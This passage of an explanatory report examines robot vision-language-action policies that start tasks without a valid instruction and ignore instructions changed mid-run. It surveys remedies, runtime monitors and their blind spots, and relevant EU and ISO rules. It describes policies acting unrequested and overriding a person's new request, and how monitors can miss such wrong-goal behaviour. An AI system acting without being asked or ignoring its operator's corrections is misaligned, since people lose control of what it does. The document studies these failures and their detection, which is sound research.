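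Jang and colleagues also gave the two GR00T checkpoints other kinds of instruction. When the instruction was for a different practised task in the same scene, the checkpoints did that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of trials. When the request was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", both checkpoints moved in every trial and completed some practised task in 61.0% and 73.0% of them. The instruction therefore determined which practised task the robot did when it named one, but not whether the robot started moving. This is unsurprising, because every demonstration pairs an instruction with a movement, so the policies had no examples of doing nothing.

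The simplest of three methods tested to prevent the robot from starting was to put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. This never kept the robot still, and it lowered SmolVLA's success rate with normal instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%.

The second method was a gate that compares the first action chunk the policy produces for the instruction with the one it produces for an empty string. If d is the distance between the two chunks, the robot may start only if

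d > τ,

where the threshold τ is the 95th percentile of the distances that random noise alone produces. For five of the six checkpoints, the gate held the arm still in at least 96% of trials with an empty, vague or nonsensical instruction, and it wrongly blocked at most 5% of normal ones. For π0.5, however, it blocked 22.0% of normal instructions and let through 34.0% of those that said "xxx". The gate might also fail in scenes that reveal the task, because a valid request may produce much the same action as an empty one.

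For the third method, they retrained GR00T three times, changing only the random seed. Each time, they replaced 15% of its instructions with empty, vague or random text and trained it to hold still in response. The resulting policies completed no tasks in 1,800 trials with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx". But depending on the input, the arm stayed within 5 cm in 87.5% to 100% of trials for one seed and in 1.0% to 57.0% for another. When it moved farther, it usually drifted slowly without touching anything, which is a much smaller problem than performing an unrequested task.

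The retraining didn't help with requests for absent objects, which is a more serious problem. All three policies started moving every time and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of trials. They had learned to recognise text that isn't an instruction, but not to check whether the robot could carry out an instruction.

A developer could instead block all movement until a command arrives. Jang and colleagues calculate that this would have prevented the 188 tasks π0.5 completed with an empty instruction, but not the 180 it completed after "do something" or the 173 after "xxx". Such a block is enough only if a person or another system first checks that each command is sensible. The experiments measured how often the policies act without a valid request in one simulated kitchen, but did not measure harm.

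### When the request changes partway through

People also change their minds after a robot has started. In *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked π0.5 for alphabet soup and then, while the arm was reaching, for salad dressing. π0.5 followed the new request in 7 of 10 trials when the change came after 8 control steps, but in only 1 of 10 when it came after 16. In 7 of the 10 trials with the later change, it still put the soup in the basket. They call this failure to respond to new instructions an instruction black hole.

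The main test used two identical bowls, one on a stove and one on a cabinet. The policies π0 and π0.5 followed the new request in all 80 trials when it came at the start, but in only 2 of 80 when it came 15 steps later. The gripper typically closed on a bowl after 37 to 51 steps, so the policies had stopped responding to new requests long before they touched anything.

Li and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation learning need not penalise this. Let χ be the execution state, which includes the images, the arm's position and its recent movement. For an instruction l and recorded actions A, training minimises the average loss

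J(π) = E[ℓ(π(· | χ, l), A)].

Call a state committed if only one instruction, g(χ), ever accompanies it in the demonstrations. If the arm is already descending towards the soup, for instance, the instruction in the demonstrations is always the one that asks for soup. Now take any policy π and make a deaf version that behaves in committed states as if it had received g(χ), whatever the user asks:

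π̃(· | χ, l) = π(· | χ, g(χ)).

In the demonstrations, l equals g(χ) in every committed state, so both versions make the same predictions on every training example and J(π̃) = J(π). They differ only when a new instruction arrives in a committed state. The training data never includes this case, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't reveal the difference.

The earlier account of scene shortcuts extends to the Goal suite. A policy there needs the instruction to begin correctly, but once the arm has moved towards an object, its position reveals the task.

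The proof shows only that training permits a policy that ignores the instruction, but the timing of the failures supports the explanation. A linear probe on image features computed without the instruction couldn't distinguish the two bowl tasks at the start, but by step 10 it identified them with at least 96% accuracy. By then the policies were already failing to follow most new requests. In the Goal suite, π0.5 followed only 12 of 48 requests for a different object at step 20. It followed all requests to put the same bowl somewhere else up to step 40, and 14 of 16 at step 60. The explanation predicts this difference, because the arm's approach reveals which object it is going for before it reveals the destination.

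Li and colleagues measured how much of the required change in movement a new instruction produced. For π0.5, this fell from 93% at the start to 1% at step 20. The policy's attention to the instruction stayed close to its original level, so the words still reached the model, as in Jiang and colleagues' measurements.

The remedy, Wormhole, moves the arm instead of trying to make the policy follow instructions better. It stores arm positions from successful runs of the new task, taken before the arm grasped anything. When the request changes, a separate controller opens the gripper, lifts the arm and moves it to a suitable stored position. The original policy then continues under the new instruction. The arm's position now suggests the new task, so the policy's reliance on that position, which caused the failure, helps the robot do the right task.

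When the change came after the policy had committed but before the grasp, Wormhole raised success from 1.2% to 93.1% with π0.5 and from 0% to 93.1% with π0. Amplifying the instruction at run time, much as counterfactual action guidance does, achieved at most 11.2% success with π0.5.

Returning the arm to its starting pose and beginning again is simpler than Wormhole and did nearly as well. It succeeded in 90.0% of trials with π0.5, and the difference from Wormhole could easily be due to chance. With π0, it succeeded in 83.8%. On the Goal suite, when the request changed to a different object at step 20, restarting π0.5 succeeded in 97.9% of trials and Wormhole in 70.8%. Wormhole's main advantage over restarting is smoother movement. Optimal transport, the mathematical matching method Wormhole uses to choose a position, made little difference in these tests, since a version without it succeeded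 in 92.5% of trials, compared with 95.0% for the full method.

Training data can also solve much of the problem. Li and colleagues generated 596 simulated episodes, most of which included a change of request, and trained π0.5 on them by ordinary behavioural cloning. Without an extra controller, the policy then followed 87.5% of new requests made after it had committed to an earlier one. Like the mirrored scenes in Equivariant Counterfactual Training, these data helped because they contained a distinction missing from the original demonstrations.

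All of this evidence comes from simulation. Both ways of moving the arm also drop whatever the gripper is holding, which could be dangerous if that is a pan of hot soup. Restarting cannot help if the policy ignores the request from the beginning. When the researchers changed the request from salad dressing to soup at step 0, π0.5 complied in only 1 of 10 trials.

### What a runtime monitor can catch

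If a policy can't be relied on to do what someone asks, a separate system might notice and stop it. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a runtime monitor as a function that gives each unfinished run τₜ a score s(τₜ), which measures how much it differs from successful runs. The monitor raises an alarm at the first moment the score exceeds a threshold δ:

T = inf{t : s(τₜ) > δ}.

Monitors differ mainly in what they compare. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) looks for several unusual observations in a row and for uncertainty about the next action. This should help it catch failures caused by a moved camera or a fogged lens. But it may miss the failure when someone asks for sauce in the soup scene, because the images are just like those in training and the policy may head for the soup with little uncertainty.

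Unusual inputs don't always lead to failure either. *SAFE* (2025) argues that treating everything unfamiliar as a failure is too strict for policies that people expect to try new tasks. It trains a small network to predict failure from a policy's internal features, using runs labelled as successes or failures. On simulated tasks left out of training, the network's average ROC-AUC was about 78%, which is the chance that it would score a random failed run above a random successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

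The failures that *SAFE* illustrates are mostly physical, such as missed grasps, slipping objects and a frozen arm. Its monitor might learn to recognise a smooth delivery of the wrong object if the training data included enough examples, but standard tests rarely involve requests for anything except the familiar target. Under certain assumptions, its method for setting the alarm threshold limits the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures.

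A newer detector also gives reasons for its alarms. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) separates a policy's internal activity into features and matches them with concepts such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". If the policy is about to close the gripper but the feature for being near the bowl is inactive, the monitor can report that the gripper is closing too early. Its ROC-AUC with π0.5 was 99.1%. But if the robot picked up the wrong bowl, the features for grasping and lifting a bowl would probably become active in the usual order, so the monitor would need a concept that connects the bowl with the request to detect the mistake.

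Darwish and colleagues build that connection into their monitor, OGAM. At each decision, it estimates what share of the policy's visual attention falls on the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, the gripper and everything else. It then compares these shares over time with those from a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if they diverge for three seconds.

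OGAM's tests on the Goal suite used reworded instructions. Across four policies, it stopped 87% to 100% of failed runs and 3% to 5% of successful ones. The median stop came after 5 to 12 seconds of a 20-second trial. In most of the failures it missed, the policy attended to the right object but fumbled it, so OGAM and a detector of physical failures could complement each other. Rewording doesn't change the goal, though, so these figures don't measure how often OGAM would stop a robot that fetches soup when asked for sauce.

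If failures are rare, most of a monitor's stops can be unnecessary even when its false-stop rate is low. The OGAM monitor stopped all 11 of the π0.5 policy's failed runs and 5 of its 119 successful ones, so about a third of the stops were unnecessary. If the policy failed in only 1% of runs and the monitor's detection and false-stop rates stayed the same, about four in five stops would be unnecessary.

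Shen and colleagues go further and let a general-purpose model correct the policy. Their system, RoboHarness-Zero, shows camera images to GPT-6 Astra, which checks whether the robot is making progress on the right object. If it isn't, the system first rewrites the instruction and can also briefly take over the arm. In one trial, the robot had to put a tool for peeling a cucumber on a cutting board but picked up a knife. A clearer description of the peeler didn't help, so the system moved the gripper to the peeler, and the policy finished the task.

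In 200 trials with Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the system raised success from 57.5% to 70.5%. It rescued 37 of the 85 trials that the policy failed on its own but lost 11 of the 115 that it would have completed. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the policy. If b is the policy's success rate alone, r the share of its successes that survive supervision and s the share of its failures that become successes, the new success rate is

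br + (1 − b)s.

With the r and s from this experiment, supervising a policy that already succeeds 95% of the time would lower its success rate to about 88%. Supervision may do less damage to other policies, since the system lost only one of 59 successes with four others. But a developer should measure both effects, because a monitor can make a reliable robot worse by interrupting runs that would have succeeded.

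### What laws and standards require

Legal and technical definitions of robustness don't establish whether a robot should respond to a new request. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, but it doesn't specify the task. A policy that fetches soup whatever anyone asks could therefore meet the definition, because it keeps performing equally well at fetching soup.

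The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. It also requires tests to show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. Neither requirement mentions changed instructions, but if a company sells a robot to fetch whatever its owner asks for, following different requests is part of its intended purpose, and tests with one request per scene would hardly cover that.

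As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply to AI in machinery. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2027 as the starting date for high-risk AI in such products. The older Machinery Directive does apply, and it requires that machinery not start unexpectedly. A robot that opens a drawer after receiving "xxx" would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It has no general definition of robustness for AI, but it requires control systems to withstand operating stresses and outside influences. It also says that systems with self-evolving behaviour must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, which could cover some wrong choices. But it is debatable whether a policy that no longer learns after training counts as self-evolving, and fetching soup and fetching sauce may both fall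 within the defined task.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, requires designers to ensure that wrong autonomous decisions don't create an unacceptable risk of harm. Under that rule, it would matter if a robot brought bleach instead of water, but rarely if it brought soup instead of sauce.

None of these texts explicitly requires a test that changes the request but keeps the scene the same. A manufacturer might still need to run one if it identifies a wrong choice as a hazard in its risk assessment.

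### Reporting the two abilities separately

Researchers can make their results much easier to interpret by pairing each condition change with a goal change. If they dim the light, they should test the policy in dim light with both the familiar request and another valid one, and report the two success rates separately. For the new request, they should also report how often the policy still goes for the original target. The hypothetical example below is for a policy trained to fetch soup, with 20 trials per request in each condition.

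| Condition | Asked for soup: success | Asked for sauce: success | Asked for sauce: went for soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 20 | 1 | 18 |
| Dim light | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Moved camera | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The average success rate of about 42% can mislead because it combines very different results. The policy fetches soup reliably in either light, but it often fails when the camera moves and should not be trusted to fetch sauce when asked.

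Even a perfect score supports only a limited claim. If the policy's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is p²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861.

Twenty successes in 20 trials give a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 86% on the success rate, and no successes in 20 give an upper bound of about 14%. To support a claim that the success rate is at least 99%, at the same confidence level, a researcher would need 299 successes without a failure.

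These bounds apply only to the conditions sampled in the trials. Twenty successes with soup on one dimly lit table are weak evidence about performance in another kitchen, and they give no lower bound for requests for sauce. The bounds also apply only to the trained policy tested, since Jang and colleagues found that changing the random seed could greatly alter whether the arm held still.

For tests that remove or replace the instruction, Jang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often the robot succeeds at the assigned task, how often it completes any task, and how often it doesn't start. They also recommend stating exactly what text the model received. One widely used software package replaces an empty instruction for GR00T N1.7 with "Perform the task", so a researcher could believe that the model had no instruction when it had a vague one.

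### Machines with only one task

Many useful robots only ever do one task. The owner of a robot that packs soup into baskets all day needs evidence that it copes with changes in lighting, worn equipment and small shifts in the cans' positions, and robustness tests can supply much of that. It doesn't matter whether the robot would fetch sauce if asked. Jang and colleagues likewise accept that when the scene alone determines the task, completing it without an instruction would be the intended behaviour.

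This holds only while the job stays the same. If the factory starts packing sauce on the same line, the old results are little evidence of how well the policy will do the new job, and the owner should test it again. A fixed-task robot can also receive the wrong product, and if it picked up whatever stood in the usual place, as the robot did in Zhou and colleagues' replacement test, it would send out the wrong goods. A barcode scanner could catch that mistake, and a start switch could keep the arm still between shifts, even if the policy got no better at using language.
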